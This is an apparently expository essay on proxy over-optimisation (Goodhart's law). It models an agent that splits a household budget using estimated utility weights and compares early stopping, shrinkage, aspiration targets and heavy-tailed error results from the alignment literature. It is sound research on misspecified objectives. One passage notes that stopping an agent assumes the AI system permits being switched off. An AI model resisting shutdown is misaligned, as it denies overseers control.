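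The "capacity" in the name is the most information a noisy communication channel can carry per use. In the shopping model, the sender picks a candidate household and the receiver sees one purchase, drawn at random according to that household's shares. When the candidates are easy to tell apart, the capacity is high, and so is the worst-case loss for an agent that must serve any of them with one budget. The 0.368 in the first example is the capacity of a channel that flips one bit in ten.

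van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, prove that the best split has the same loss for every candidate to which the least favourable probabilities give weight. They also show that an equal split never has a D above log k. If the agent knows nothing about the household, that is the best guarantee available. Any split gives some good at most 1/k of the budget, and the household might want only that good. For ten goods the guarantee protects just 10% of the budget's value. If the agent knows that no good has a true share above 20%, the worst household wants five goods equally, and an equal split protects half the value.

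A limit on the errors can also lead to shrinkage without any prior. If the estimates of 0.2 for A and 1.2 for B are each certainly within a factor of 2 of the truth, B's true share is between 60% and 96%. An agent that takes the estimates at face value spends 85.7% on B and loses 17.9% of the budget if the true share is 60%. Spending 80.3% on B instead makes the losses at the two extremes equal and cuts the worst case to 10.2%. Like the Bayesian agent, this cautious agent spends closer to an even split, but it does so without assuming which weights are likely.

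This caution wastes information when the agent has some idea of the probabilities. If the agent is 95% sure that the household's shares are 90% and 10% rather than the reverse, averaging the shares puts 86% of the budget on the first good. The average loss is then equivalent to 7.7% of the budget, against 30.8% for the equal split, but if the shares turn out to be the reverse, the loss is equivalent to 76.8% of the budget. The equal split makes sense only if the agent has little confidence in the 95% estimate, or if a loss that large would be intolerable for reasons that log-linear utility leaves out.

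## When pursuing the proxy further does harm

The rules so far choose a final budget. An agent that changes the household's spending gradually can also stop part-way, which is worth doing if the last part of the change does harm. Suppose the household starts with a share f0_j on good j, and the agent moves the budget in a straight line towards the proxy shares. After a fraction t of the move, good j gets

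f_j(t) = (1 − t) f0_j + t v_j.

The first two derivatives of true utility along this path are

u′(t) = C Σ w_j (v_j − f0_j) / f_j(t),

u″(t) = −C Σ w_j (v_j − f0_j)² / f_j(t)².

The second derivative is never positive, so true utility can rise and then fall, but it can't fall and then rise. It peaks at most once. At the end of the path f_j(1) = v_j, and the slope there is

u′(1) = C (1 − Σ w_j f0_j / v_j).

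Over-optimisation therefore occurs before the end whenever

Σ w_j f0_j / v_j > 1.

Each ratio f0_j / v_j is the starting amount of a good divided by its final amount, and the sum is the average of these ratios weighted by the true shares. Similarly, true utility rises at the start of the path (t = 0) if Σ w_j v_j / f0_j is above 1. Proxy utility rises all the way, because its slope, found by replacing w_j with v_j, reaches zero only at the end.

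In the example with true weights of 3 and 6, an agent that starts from an equal split moves B's share from 50% to 85.7%. The sum for the end of the path is

(1/3)(0.5 / 0.143) + (2/3)(0.5 / 0.857) = 1.56,

so the agent goes too far. The sum for the beginning is 1.24, so the household gains at first.

| Progress along the path | Share on B | Proxy gain achieved | Budget-equivalent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
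| 0% | 50% | 0% | 5.5% |
| 25% | 58.9% | 40% | 1.3% |
| 47% | 66.7% | 67% | 0% |
| 87% | 80.9% | 97% | 5.5% |
| 100% | 85.7% | 100% | 10.9% |

The household is best off if the agent stops 47% of the way. By 87%, the household has lost everything it gained, and pursuing the last 3% of the proxy's gain leaves it worse off than if the agent had done nothing.

With two goods, the path overshoots if it passes the true share, so the test is hardly needed. With more goods, the path usually misses the true optimum. If the agent's proxy omits a good that the household was buying, v_j is zero and the sum is infinite, so over-optimisation is certain, though it can come late. Suppose a household values ten goods equally but starts with 55% of its budget on one and 5% on each of the others, and the proxy omits one of the 5% goods. The household's loss falls from 36.4% at the start to 14.9% when the agent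 is 71% of the way to the proxy's optimum. The loss then rises, but the household remains better off than at the start until the agent is about 99% of the way. It loses everything when the agent reaches the proxy's optimum.

A common kind of caution produces a straight path. Suppose the agent maximises Σ v_j log f_j minus a penalty of λ D(f0‖f) for straying from the starting budget. Apart from a constant, this objective is Σ (v_j + λ f0_j) log f_j, which is also log-linear. Its best shares are (v_j + λ f0_j) / (1 + λ), the point on the path with t = 1/(1 + λ). Lowering λ moves the agent along the path. An agent that takes a different route may reach its peak earlier, later or not at all.

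### Ideal and actual proxy loss

Neth measures the damage from a proxy in two ways. Ideal proxy loss is the proxy loss calculated earlier, C D(w‖v). Actual proxy loss is the utility of the starting state minus the true utility at the proxy's optimum, so it is negative if the agent improves on the status quo. In the shopping model,

actual loss = C Σ w_j log(f0_j / v_j) = C D(w‖v) − C D(w‖f0).

In the example, ideal loss is 1.03 and actual loss from an equal split is 0.52.

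Actual loss and the path test use the same ratios, but actual loss averages their logarithms. Since the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, a positive actual loss implies that the agent has gone too far. The agent can also go too far without causing an actual loss. If the household starts with only 30% on B, the agent still overshoots, but the household's loss falls from 24.8% of its budget to 10.9%. The household would do better still if it stopped the agent in time.

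According to Neth, finding the true utility function is better than maximising the proxy if it costs less than the ideal loss. A household that can also keep its current budget split should often pay less than that. In the example, with 90 to spend, knowing the true weights is worth 9.77 if the household would otherwise let the agent finish maximising the proxy, but only 4.96 if it could keep its equal split. In general, the knowledge is worth either the ideal loss or the ideal loss minus the actual loss, whichever is smaller.

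### One household or an average over many

The household in the example could stop the agent at 47% only by knowing the true weights. An agent that doesn't know them needs to know what happens on average. Heitzig and Dima therefore separate two questions. The "ex post" question is whether true utility always rises with proxy utility, given one true utility function and one estimate of it. In the shopping model it doesn't, unless the estimated shares are exactly right, because moving from the true optimum to the proxy's optimum raises proxy utility and lowers true utility. The "ex ante" question is whether options that rank higher on the proxy are better on average across many true functions and estimates.

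They studied the ex ante question by simulation. Using the random model described earlier, they drew sets of true weights and several noisy estimates of each set. They drew about 1,000 budget splits uniformly at random and ranked them by each true and each estimated utility function. They then averaged the true utilities at each proxy rank.

At σ = 1, average true utility rose all the way up the proxy ranking. It was about −50 for the split ranked 200th from the bottom and about −37 for the top one. But the ranking was still far from reliable, since a split with a proxy rank of 800 had a median true rank of about 750 and a 25% chance of a true rank below about 560. At σ = 3, average true utility rose until a proxy rank of about 950 and then dropped sharply over the top 50, so always choosing the split at the 95th percentile was better than always choosing the top one.

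The fall was larger when σ was high, η was low and there were few goods. When η is low, the goods are nearly equal in value, so most of the differences between the estimates are errors. Heitzig and Dima think the number of goods may matter because of the sampling. When there are many goods, almost all random splits are mediocre, so few come close enough to an optimum to reveal a fall.

In the simulation, the proxy identified bad splits more reliably than good ones. The splits it ranks lowest spend almost nothing on some good, which is bad for every simulated household, but its choice of the best splits depends on the estimated weights, which may be wrong.

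The agent overshoots because it reads noise as information. Noisy estimates tend to exaggerate the differences between goods, so an agent that takes them at face value moves too far from an equal split. The path test shows that this happens on average at any level of noise. With f0_j = 1/k,

Σ w_j f0_j / v_j = (1/k) Σ_j Σ_i w_i exp(e_i − e_j).

The exponential is 1 when i = j. Otherwise e_i − e_j is normal with mean 0 and variance 2σ², and its exponential averages exp(σ²). The average of the whole sum is therefore

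1/k + (1 − 1/k) exp(σ²),

which exceeds 1 whenever there is any noise and more than one good. For ten goods it is 1.26 at σ = 0.5 and 2.55 at σ = 1. So, averaged over the errors, the household's utility is always falling by the end of the path, whatever its true weights.

For moderate noise the fall is small. With many goods, the average D after a fraction t of the move is

η²/2 − E log(1 − t + t exp(s)),

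where s is k v_j on a log scale for goods counted by their true shares. It is normal with mean (η² − σ²)/2 and variance η² + σ². Numerical integration with η = 1 and σ = 0.5 gives a loss of 10.3% for stopping 80% of the way, compared with 11.8% for finishing. At σ = 1, stopping halfway reduces the loss from 39.3% to 25.2%, not far from the 22.1% that the best shrinkage rule achieves.

The simulation found no fall at σ = 1 partly because its ranking combines splits on both sides of the proxy's optimum. In the two-good example, spending 50% and 99.2% on B give the same proxy utility, but they cost the household 5.5% and 62.1% of its budget. Random splits with this proxy utility are about 12 times as likely to be near 50% as near 99.2%, but their average loss is 12.1%, slightly more than the 10.9% at the proxy's optimum. Moving up the ranking can therefore help on average even though moving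 from an equal split towards the proxy's optimum does harm. A sample of 1,000 splits also contains few very close to the proxy's optimum, especially with many goods. The simulation shows that the top-ranked split was the best choice by rank at σ = 1, but it doesn't rule out a better choice that also uses the starting budget.

An agent that shrinks its estimates correctly avoids this problem, because its proxy is the expected value of true utility. Heitzig and Dima expect this too, but warn that the fall could return if the agent is wrong about η or σ.

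### Utility inferred from rankings

Unlike the shopping agent, the agent in Heitzig and Dima's second model doesn't know the form of the human's utility function. The human cares about five quantities, each between −1 and 1. True utility is a random polynomial multiplied by a factor that makes it zero at the edges of the range. The human ranks 20 example states, judging them with small random errors. The agent then looks for a polynomial that reproduces the ranking, keeping the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients as small as possible.

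Each of the 100 runs compared true and proxy ranks for 1,000 new states. The state that the proxy ranked highest was among the best 100 by true rank in about a quarter of the runs, and among the worst 200 in another quarter. An agent that maximises this proxy therefore has about a 25% chance of an outcome in the worst fifth, compared with 20% for an agent that chooses at random.

The difference between 25% and 20% is weak evidence that the proxy is worse than chance at avoiding bad states, because with 100 runs the standard error is about 4 percentage points. The 25% rate of landing in the best tenth differs much more clearly from the 10% expected by chance. The top choice seems to offer a better chance of an excellent outcome and perhaps also a higher risk of a terrible one.

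Poor results are unsurprising here because the agent has little information. The polynomial goes up to the third power in each of five variables, so it can have up to 4⁵ = 1,024 coefficients, and the agent must infer them from one ranking of 20 states. Many polynomials fit that ranking but rank other states differently. In the shopping model, by contrast, an agent with ten goods has only nine ratios to get right, and the logarithm guarantees that it buys some of every good that has a positive weight.

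### Heavy-tailed errors

Several researchers have tried to explain over-optimisation without assuming a particular utility function. They model the proxy as the true goal plus an error, and ask what happens to the goal as an agent selects for higher proxy scores. The answer depends largely on how common extreme errors are. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as that value grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

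El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied options whose proxy errors are independent of the goal. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top-scoring options falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the goal is bounded and the error is exponential, the goal stops improving at some point, but further selection does no harm. If the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law, which has a heavy tail, the goal rises and then falls back to its level without selection. It falls because very high scores come almost entirely from extreme errors, which are as common among poor options as among good ones.

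Errors that are independent of the goal can cancel all the benefit of selection, but errors that depend on it can do much more harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the goal falls without limit as selection on the proxy strengthens, even though the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of the goal. The error has a heavier tail at worse values of the goal, so the highest proxy scores increasingly come from very bad options.

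In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) reach similar conclusions for agents that pay a penalty, measured by KL divergence, for departing from their initial behaviour. If the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, an agent can get an arbitrarily high expected proxy score for an arbitrarily small penalty by making extreme errors slightly more likely, while its true utility can stay where it started. If true utility and the error are independent and light-tailed, and true utility has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises true utility without limit.

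The independence assumption also matters. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true utility is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when true utility is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Under full independence, selecting for higher scores would raise average true utility without limit. In the example, nearly all high scores come from the middle range, where the errors are, and average true utility approaches 1 because options at the top of that range need the smallest error to reach any given score. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but they are right that it is finite. Making the proxy more accurate for the best options can therefore make selection less useful.

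Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. For a goal and an error that are jointly normal, with the goal more variable than the error, they find that the goal keeps rising although its correlation with the proxy vanishes. They call this benign. If a is the goal's variance, b the error's variance and c their covariance, the average goal among options scoring above a high threshold m is approximately

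m (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

The condition that a exceeds b matters because it guarantees that a + c is positive. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the formula gives −0.25m, so selection lowers the goal even though nothing is heavy-tailed. Majka and El-Mhamdi also give a heavy-tailed example in which large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. The goal then falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. How the error depends on the goal can therefore matter more than how heavy the error's tail is.

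These theorems don't apply directly to the shopping model. They describe what happens as the proxy score grows without limit, but under a fixed budget a log-linear proxy has a finite maximum. The agent reaches it and stops. The error also isn't independent of the goal, since both depend on the same budget shares. Apart from a constant, the error is

Σ (ĉ_j − c_j) log f_j,

where ĉ_j is the estimated weight. It is largest when the household gets almost none of an under-weighted good, which is exactly when true utility is very low.

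Over-optimisation does harm in the shopping model even though the error is light-tailed. If every split of the budget among k goods is equally likely, the chance that good j gets less than a small share y is about (k − 1) y. The chance that −log f_j exceeds x is therefore about (k − 1) exp(−x), which is an exponential tail. Maximising a bounded proxy can also do harm, even if a bounded or light-tailed proxy prevents catastrophic Goodhart, as Kwa and colleagues suggest. They use that term for unlimited proxy scores with no gain in true utility.

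El-Mhamdi and Hoang informally discuss a case much closer to that of a forgotten good, in which the proxy has no long upper tail but the goal has a long lower tail. The largest errors then come from the worst values of the goal. They call this discussion speculative because the error and the goal are probably dependent, a case their theorems don't cover. The log-linear model is a simple example where one can calculate the result.

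Heavy tails affect the shopping model through the weights. Log-normal errors are heavy-tailed, so a good whose weight is extremely overestimated can take most of the money. The tail of the errors across goods determines where the proxy's optimum lies.

### The geometric account

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains over-optimisation by the shape of the set of options. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from numerical rewards which actions to take in each state of its environment. We can describe its behaviour by how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later times. Total reward is a linear function of these frequencies, and the possible frequencies form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces.

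Suppose the agent starts inside this solid and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the proxy and the true reward point in directions less than 90 degrees apart, true reward rises at first. When the agent hits a face, it has to turn and slide along it. After this turn or any later one, the new direction still raises the proxy, but it may be more than 90 degrees from the direction of the true reward, in which case true reward falls.

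In the shopping model, true reward can also rise and then fall as the agent pursues the proxy, but for a different reason. With linear utility, this can't happen along a straight line, so the path must bend. Log-linear utility can rise and then fall along a straight path because each extra unit of money spent on a good adds less utility the more the household already has of it. The agent can therefore overshoot without reaching any boundary.

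Karwowski and colleagues tested how common over-optimisation is in small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and used mixtures of each pair as proxies, some close to the true reward and others far from it. True reward fell at some point as they optimised the proxy harder in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, so a fall was neither rare nor inevitable. The figure depends on how they generated the proxies, so it isn't an estimate for proxies that people design.

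### Stopping early

Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping before true reward can fall. The rule requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The agent stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below a threshold set by that limit, because going further would lower at least one true reward function within the limit. The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. If the assumed limit is too small, the guarantee no longer holds.

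The shopping model has an equivalent rule, which can be expensive to follow. Suppose again that each of the agent's estimates is within a factor of 2 of the truth, so that B's true share is between 60% and 96%. Starting from an equal split, the agent can be sure of helping only until B's share of spending reaches 60%. Stopping there costs the household 0.9% of its budget if B's true share is two thirds, 14.7% if the estimates are exactly right, and 30.2% if the true share is 96%.

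Preventing any fall in utility is a different aim from limiting the worst loss. The split that minimises the worst loss, calculated earlier, puts 80.3% on B and keeps the loss to at most 10.2%. The last part of the move to that split may do harm, but stopping sooner might do more. Preventing any fall makes sense only if harm caused by the agent is worse than an equal loss from leaving things as they were. The household might take that view if its own old habits are easier to correct than the agent's changes.

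Neth suggests a strategy called "chill optimization", which requires less knowledge of the errors. The agent pursues the proxy until someone notices that things are getting worse, then stops, and the cycle repeats with a better proxy. Someone must be able to tell whether true utility is rising or falling, but they don't have to measure it.

On the straight path, reacting slightly late loses little utility, because utility is almost flat near its peak. If the household in the example reacts when the agent has passed the best point by 10% of the path's length, it loses only 0.3% of its budget. The flatness also makes the decline hard to detect at first. The strategy gives no protection against an agent that jumps straight to the proxy's optimum, as a shopper can in a single trip.

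Neth also notes that the effects of a change may be delayed, and that utility may fall for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a natural disaster. With an AI system, the strategy also assumes that the system allows people to switch it off. These problems are worse for goods whose absence goes unnoticed for a long time. In the ten-good example, the household's utility peaks 71% of the way along but stays above its starting level until 99%. Someone who compares the present only with the original budget would notice the harm far too late.

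An agent with no information about its errors can still insure against them by stopping slightly early. Stopping 95% of the way gives the same guarantee as the 5% floor for listed goods, and the two are identical if the starting point is an equal split. In the ten-good example, the household loses 24.3% of its budget instead of all of it.

### Aspiration targets

The SatisfIA project gives the agent targets, called aspirations, instead of having it maximise. In the project's simplest algorithm, the target is an expected total. The agent works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could reach, and the target must lie between them. At each step, the agent either takes an action expected to meet the target or randomises between one expected to fall short and one expected to exceed it, so that the average matches the target. If the agent's predictions are correct, the expected total equals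 the target.

In the project's example, a household eats 21 apples a week and likes to keep 5 in reserve, so it asks for 26 minus the number it already has. The agent has no reason to buy more than that and needs no estimate of how much the household values apples, but the household must know how many it wants. Setting a target for every good would amount to writing out the whole budget, and any good the household forgot would have no target.

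Someone could instead give the shopping agent a proxy utility target below the maximum. Choosing the best target requires knowing about the errors in the weights. In the example, the best target is the level the agent reaches when it starts from an equal split and makes two thirds of the possible gain. If the estimated weights were exactly right, any target below the maximum would lose utility.

More than one budget can meet even a well-chosen target. An agent asked for the proxy utility of an equal split could spend either 50% or 99.2% on B, with very different results for the household. The agent therefore needs a rule for choosing among them, such as staying as close as possible to the starting budget.

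Randomising is also a poor way to reach an intermediate level when utility is log-linear. If the agent tosses a coin between an equal split and the proxy's optimum, the average loss is equivalent to 8.2% of the budget. If it instead averages the two allocations, putting 67.9% on B, the loss is 0.03%. An extreme version of the algorithm, which randomises between maximising and minimising the proxy, isn't possible here because a log-linear proxy has no minimum.

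## How the loss changes with other utility functions

Every formula so far depends on the logarithm, which fixes how quickly a good loses value as the household gets more of it. A more general version replaces log x_j with a power:

u = Σ c_j x_j^(1−γ) / (1 − γ).

The marginal utility of good j is then c_j / x_j^γ, so marginal utility falls faster when γ is larger. Doubling the amount divides marginal utility by about 1.4 when γ is 0.5, by 2 when γ is 1 and by 16 when γ is 4. Utility is linear when γ = 0. At γ = 1 the utility formula divides by zero, so we use log x instead, because (x^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ) approaches log x as γ approaches 1 and subtracting a constant from utility doesn't change any choices.

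At the best split, the last unit of money adds the same utility on every good, which gives

x_1 / x_2 = ((c_1 / c_2) × (p_2 / p_1))^(1/γ).

The exponent 1/γ is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of the amounts falls when the relative price rises by 1%. It is high for two brands of rice, because the household will swap one for the other, and low for food and medicine.

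The optimal budget share g_j is proportional to c_j^(1/γ) × p_j^(1−1/γ), so it depends on prices unless γ = 1. With the earlier weights of 3 and 6 and equal prices, the household wants to spend 80% of its budget on B if γ is 0.5, two thirds if γ is 1 and 54% if γ is 4.

### The exact loss

For a budget B and any shares f_j, true utility is proportional to

B^(1−γ) Σ g_j^γ f_j^(1−γ) / (1 − γ),

because c_j p_j^(γ−1) is proportional to g_j^γ. The sum equals 1 when f_j = g_j. If the agent spends shares v_j instead, the household does as well as it would with a fraction s of the budget correctly spent, where

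s = (Σ g_j^γ v_j^(1−γ))^(1/(1−γ)).

The budget-equivalent loss is 1 − s. The quantity −log s is the Rényi divergence of order γ between the optimal and actual shares, which reduces to KL divergence at γ = 1.

*Gambling and Rényi Divergence* (Bleuler, Lapidoth and Pfister, 2019) proves the same formula for a gambler who bets on horses. The winning probabilities replace the weights, and the odds replace the amount that a unit of money buys. The loss can be interpreted as money here too. Economists value a gamble by its certainty equivalent, which *Characterisation of quantum betting tasks in terms of Arimoto mutual information* (Ducuara and Skrzypczyk, 2021) defines as the sure sum that is as good as the gamble. *Multivariate Rényi divergences characterise betting games with multiple lotteries* (Ducuara, Haapasalo and Takakura, 2026) extends the link between certainty equivalents and Rényi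 divergence to several lotteries, with a separate degree of risk aversion for each.

For the gambler, γ measures risk aversion. In the shopping model, it measures willingness to substitute, because the budget-equivalent loss depends only on how the household ranks bundles it is certain to receive. Soklakov (2018), in *Economics of disagreement*, uses data on stock returns to estimate that investors' risk aversion is between 1 and 2.5. The same range is realistic for the household if its utility has the power form, because γ then determines both risk aversion and willingness to substitute. But someone can be cautious about gambles and still not care which brand of rice they eat, so evidence about investors isn't enough to establish how well one good replaces another.

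### Small errors

If the agent multiplies a weight by exp(e_j), it multiplies its spending on that good by exp(e_j/γ) before rescaling the shares to add up to 1. Soklakov finds the same elasticity in betting: an investor's chosen payoff responds to disagreement with the market in proportion to 1 divided by risk aversion. In the shopping model, the agent's shares are

v_j = g_j exp(e_j/γ) / Σ g_i exp(e_i/γ),

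and substituting them into the formula for s gives

−log s = log Σ g_j exp(e_j/γ) − (1/(1−γ)) log Σ g_j exp((1−γ)e_j/γ).

As with the logarithm, an error common to all the weights cancels. Define the deviations d_j and their variance V as before, but with the optimal budget shares as the weights. The earlier approximation then becomes, for any number t that keeps t × d_j small,

log Σ g_j exp(t d_j) ≈ t² V / 2.

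The first term has t = 1/γ and contributes V/(2γ²). The second has t = (1−γ)/γ and takes off (1−γ)V/(2γ²). What remains is

−log s ≈ V / (2γ),

and for small errors this is also the budget-equivalent loss. The half-variance rule is the case γ = 1. A variance of 0.04, which means that the estimates are typically wrong by about 20%, costs 4% of the budget if γ is 0.5, 2% if γ is 1 and 0.5% if γ is 4.

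A higher γ increases the loss from any given misspending, but it also makes the agent respond less to its wrong weights. The response is proportional to 1/γ and the loss rises with the square of the response, so a higher γ reduces the loss overall.

The approximation works when the errors are small compared with γ. At γ = 0.1, overstating a good's weight by 20% multiplies spending on that good by about 6 before rescaling, which makes the approximation useless. But it is exact when there are many goods and the log errors are independent and normally distributed. If those errors have a standard deviation of 1, taking the estimates at face value costs 63.2% of the budget at γ = 0.5, 39.3% at γ = 1 and 11.8% at γ = 4.

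When the goods differ in value, the comparison is less simple because V depends on the optimal shares, which change with γ. In the original example, with estimates of 0.2 and 1.2 and equal prices, the loss is 8.6% at γ = 0.5, 10.9% at γ = 1 and 3.7% at γ = 4. It is lower at 0.5 than at 1 because a household that substitutes easily wants only 20% of its budget spent on A, so it loses less when the agent neglects A.

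### Forgotten goods

If γ is below 1, utility from a good falls to zero when the household has none of it, and not to minus infinity, so the household can survive an omission. Suppose it wants to spend equally on k goods and the agent forgets one. The agent spends 1/(k−1) on each of the others, and

Σ g_j^γ v_j^(1−γ) = (k−1) × (1/k)^γ × (1/(k−1))^(1−γ) = ((k−1)/k)^γ.

Raising this to the power 1/(1−γ) gives the fraction of the budget's value that the household keeps:

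s = ((k−1)/k)^(γ/(1−γ)).

With ten goods, the loss is 10% at γ = 0.5, 27% at γ = 0.75 and 61% at γ = 0.9. At γ = 1 or more, the loss is total because utility falls without limit as the amount of a good approaches zero.

If the agent forgets a good with optimal share g but divides the money correctly among the rest, the household keeps a fraction (1 − g)^(γ/(1−γ)). At γ = 0.5 the loss equals the good's share. Below γ = 1 each further omission increases the loss, whereas under the logarithm forgetting three goods was no worse than forgetting one. At γ = 0.9, forgetting two of the ten goods causes a loss of 86.6%.

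Stronger curvature therefore reduces the loss from small errors and increases the loss from omissions. The table shows the budget-equivalent loss when the agent gets one of ten equal goods wrong.

| Error in one good's weight | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times too low | 2.4% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 10 times too low | 8.1% | 12.7% | 7.9% |
| 10,000 times too low | 10.0% | 55.8% | 76.4% |
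| Forgotten | 10.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 times too high | 66.9% | 33.7% | 4.5% |

Raising γ shrinks the agent's response to a small error in a weight, but not its response to an omission. A weight of zero means no spending at any positive γ, so γ changes only how much damage the misspending does. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so the same misspent budget is at least as bad at a higher γ.

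### The direction of error reverses at γ = 2

With logarithmic utility, overstating a minor good's weight reduces utility more than understating it by the same factor. At γ = 4 the table shows the opposite, with a loss of 4.5% when the weight is ten times too high and 7.9% when it is ten times too low.

The change happens at γ = 2, where s takes a simple form. For one good with optimal share g and a weight wrong by a factor r,

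1/s = (1 − g + g√r) × (1 − g + g/√r).

Replacing r by 1/r swaps the two factors and leaves the product alone, so both directions of error cost exactly the same. For small errors at other values of γ, taking the earlier approximation one step further gives a difference between over-weighting and under-weighting of

(2 − γ) g(1 − g)(1 − 2g) e³ / (3γ²).

Setting γ = 1 gives the earlier result. For a good with less than half the optimal budget, overstating its weight does more harm than understating it if γ is below 2, and less if γ is above 2. Someone deciding which estimates to check therefore needs a rough idea of how replaceable the goods are. If the household can easily do without a minor good, the main danger is that the agent buys far too much of it.

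### Linear utility

At γ = 0, marginal utility doesn't fall. Each unit of money spent on good j adds c_j / p_j, however much of it the household already has, so the best plan spends the whole budget on the good with the highest ratio. The agent spends the whole budget on the good with the highest estimated ratio, so its errors reduce utility only if they make it choose the wrong good.

With true weights of 3 for A and 6 for B and equal prices, the agent's estimates of 0.2 and 1.2 lead it to buy only B. This is the correct choice, so the error that caused a 10.9% loss under the logarithm causes none here. But if B is four times as expensive as A, the true weights per unit of money are 3 and 1.5, while the estimated ones are 0.2 and 0.3. The agent still buys only B, and the household loses half the utility its budget could have bought.

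Small errors can change the choice only when two goods are nearly tied. Suppose every estimate is within a factor exp(d) of the truth, and write b for the true value for money of the chosen good and b* for that of the best one. The chosen good's estimate is at most b exp(d), the best good's is at least b* exp(−d), and the agent chose the higher. So

b exp(d) ≥ b* exp(−d), and the loss 1 − b/b* is at most 1 − exp(−2d).

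If every estimate is within a factor of 1.1, the household loses at most 17.4%, and it loses nothing if the best good beats the runner-up by more than a factor of 1.21. If the estimates are within a factor of 2, it can lose up to 75%.

Small errors cause a much smaller worst-case loss under logarithmic utility than under linear utility. In the logarithmic worst case, some log errors are d and the others are −d. This is equivalent to one good's weight being wrong by a factor of exp(2d), so the earlier bound for a single wrong weight limits the divergence to d²/2. If the estimates are within a factor of 1.1, the loss is therefore less than 0.5%. As the errors shrink, the worst loss shrinks in proportion to d² under logarithmic utility, but only in proportion to d under linear utility.

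Omissions, by contrast, are often harmless under linear utility. If the agent omits nine goods out of ten, the household loses no utility as long as the tenth gives the best value for money. If the agent omits the best good, the household loses only the difference in utility between spending its budget on that good and spending it on the best remaining one.

### Armstrong's case for extreme choices

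Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, argues that spending everything on one good can be exactly right under linear returns, although it looks like a typical failure of proxy maximisation. In his example, a robot on a row of three squares can move one square per turn or stay put. One possible reward function gives 1 for every turn on the left square, and the other gives 1 for every turn on the right. The robot assigns the first a 50.1% probability of being correct and can't learn more. Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever.

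The second reward function then gets nothing because of a difference of 0.2 percentage points. Armstrong replies that someone who cared only about the right square would have endorsed the policy before knowing which function would be more probable. If both functions were equally likely to be the more probable one, the policy gives each an even chance of getting every turn. A robot that walked back and forth without pausing would be on each square for only a quarter of the turns and waste the other half in the middle.

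If the extreme policy still looks wrong, Armstrong thinks it is because we know something about our preferences that the model leaves out. The most important candidate is diminishing returns. He points out that a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both. More generally, two small changes may cancel out, while the same changes a million times larger would make the world much worse.

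To show the effect, he lets the reward for another turn on a square fall slowly, to 1/(log n + 1) after n turns there, which is 0.13 after a thousand turns and 0.07 after a million. He also discounts the robot's later rewards. The best policy now returns to both squares infinitely often, as long as neither of the two probabilities is zero.

Other omissions can also justify the fear. The true function may be complicated, and a learning process that favours simple functions will give it too little probability or leave it out. Armstrong considers this probably the most important problem to solve. The agent may also favour functions that are easy to satisfy or that reach very high values in unusual situations. Putting all the candidate functions on a common scale deals with this, though Armstrong accepts that every standard way of doing so adds small distortions.

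The argument is sound for an agent whose beliefs can be trusted, but the agreement in advance depends on symmetry. As Armstrong says, if the true function is usually the complicated one, its supporters should expect to lose and would not agree to the gamble.

His result about diminishing returns is also weaker than it first appears. One commenter, Pattern, doubted how far the benefit of switching generalises and added that we probably don't want the robot to run for ever. Switching can indeed take a very long time to become worthwhile. If the probabilities are 90% and 10%, a turn on the left is worth more than any turn on the right until log n reaches 8, after about 3,000 turns. At 99% and 1%, log n has to reach 98, which takes more than 10^42 turns, so the robot never visits the right square in any realistic period.

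The shopping model has the same limitation. Suppose there are two possible households, with probabilities p and 1 − p, and each wants a single good that the other doesn't value. With equal prices and utilities on the same scale, the agent divides the budget in the ratio (p/(1−p))^(1/γ). If the probabilities are 90% and 10%, the less likely household gets 36.6% of the budget at γ = 4, 10% at γ = 1, 1.2% at γ = 0.5 and less than a billionth at γ = 0.1. It gets some of the budget at any positive γ, but it gets much only when the utility function is substantially curved.

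### Replies in the comments

Rohin Shah, who ran the Alignment Newsletter, pointed out that Armstrong's robot can't learn which reward function is correct. If a robot can gather information, he wrote, it almost always does worse by treating the most likely function or the average as a fixed target. Armstrong agreed. In his example, finding out which function is correct would raise the expected reward from 50.1% of the maximum to nearly 100%.

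Another commenter warned that the exact shape of the diminishing returns may be hard to infer, and that wrong rates could cause milder versions of the same problem. Suppose a log-linear household has true shares of 90% and 10%. An agent that uses the right weights but sets γ to 0.5 spends 98.8% on the first good, which costs the household 11.9% of its budget. If it sets γ to 2, it spends 75% on the first good and the loss is 7.0%. If it treats utility as linear, it buys only the first good and the household loses everything. Overestimating γ is the safer mistake here because it has the same effect as shrinkage. At γ = 2, the agent uses the square roots of the weights.

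The commenter also noticed that averaging over candidate utility functions lets those with the most slowly diminishing marginal utility dominate. At 1,000 units, for example, a linear candidate gives a utility of 1,000 and a logarithmic one 6.9, so their average is almost linear. Armstrong's answer was again to rescale the candidates.

Armstrong adds two compromise squares. One gives the first function 0.7 and the second 0.5, and the other does the reverse. The robot then chooses the first of these, which raises its expected reward from 0.501 to 0.60 and gives each function at least half of its maximum. It would return to the pure left square only if the first function's probability exceeded 62.5%. In a contrasting example, the robot chooses a square that gives the first function 1.5 and the second −0.1, which actively lowers the second function.

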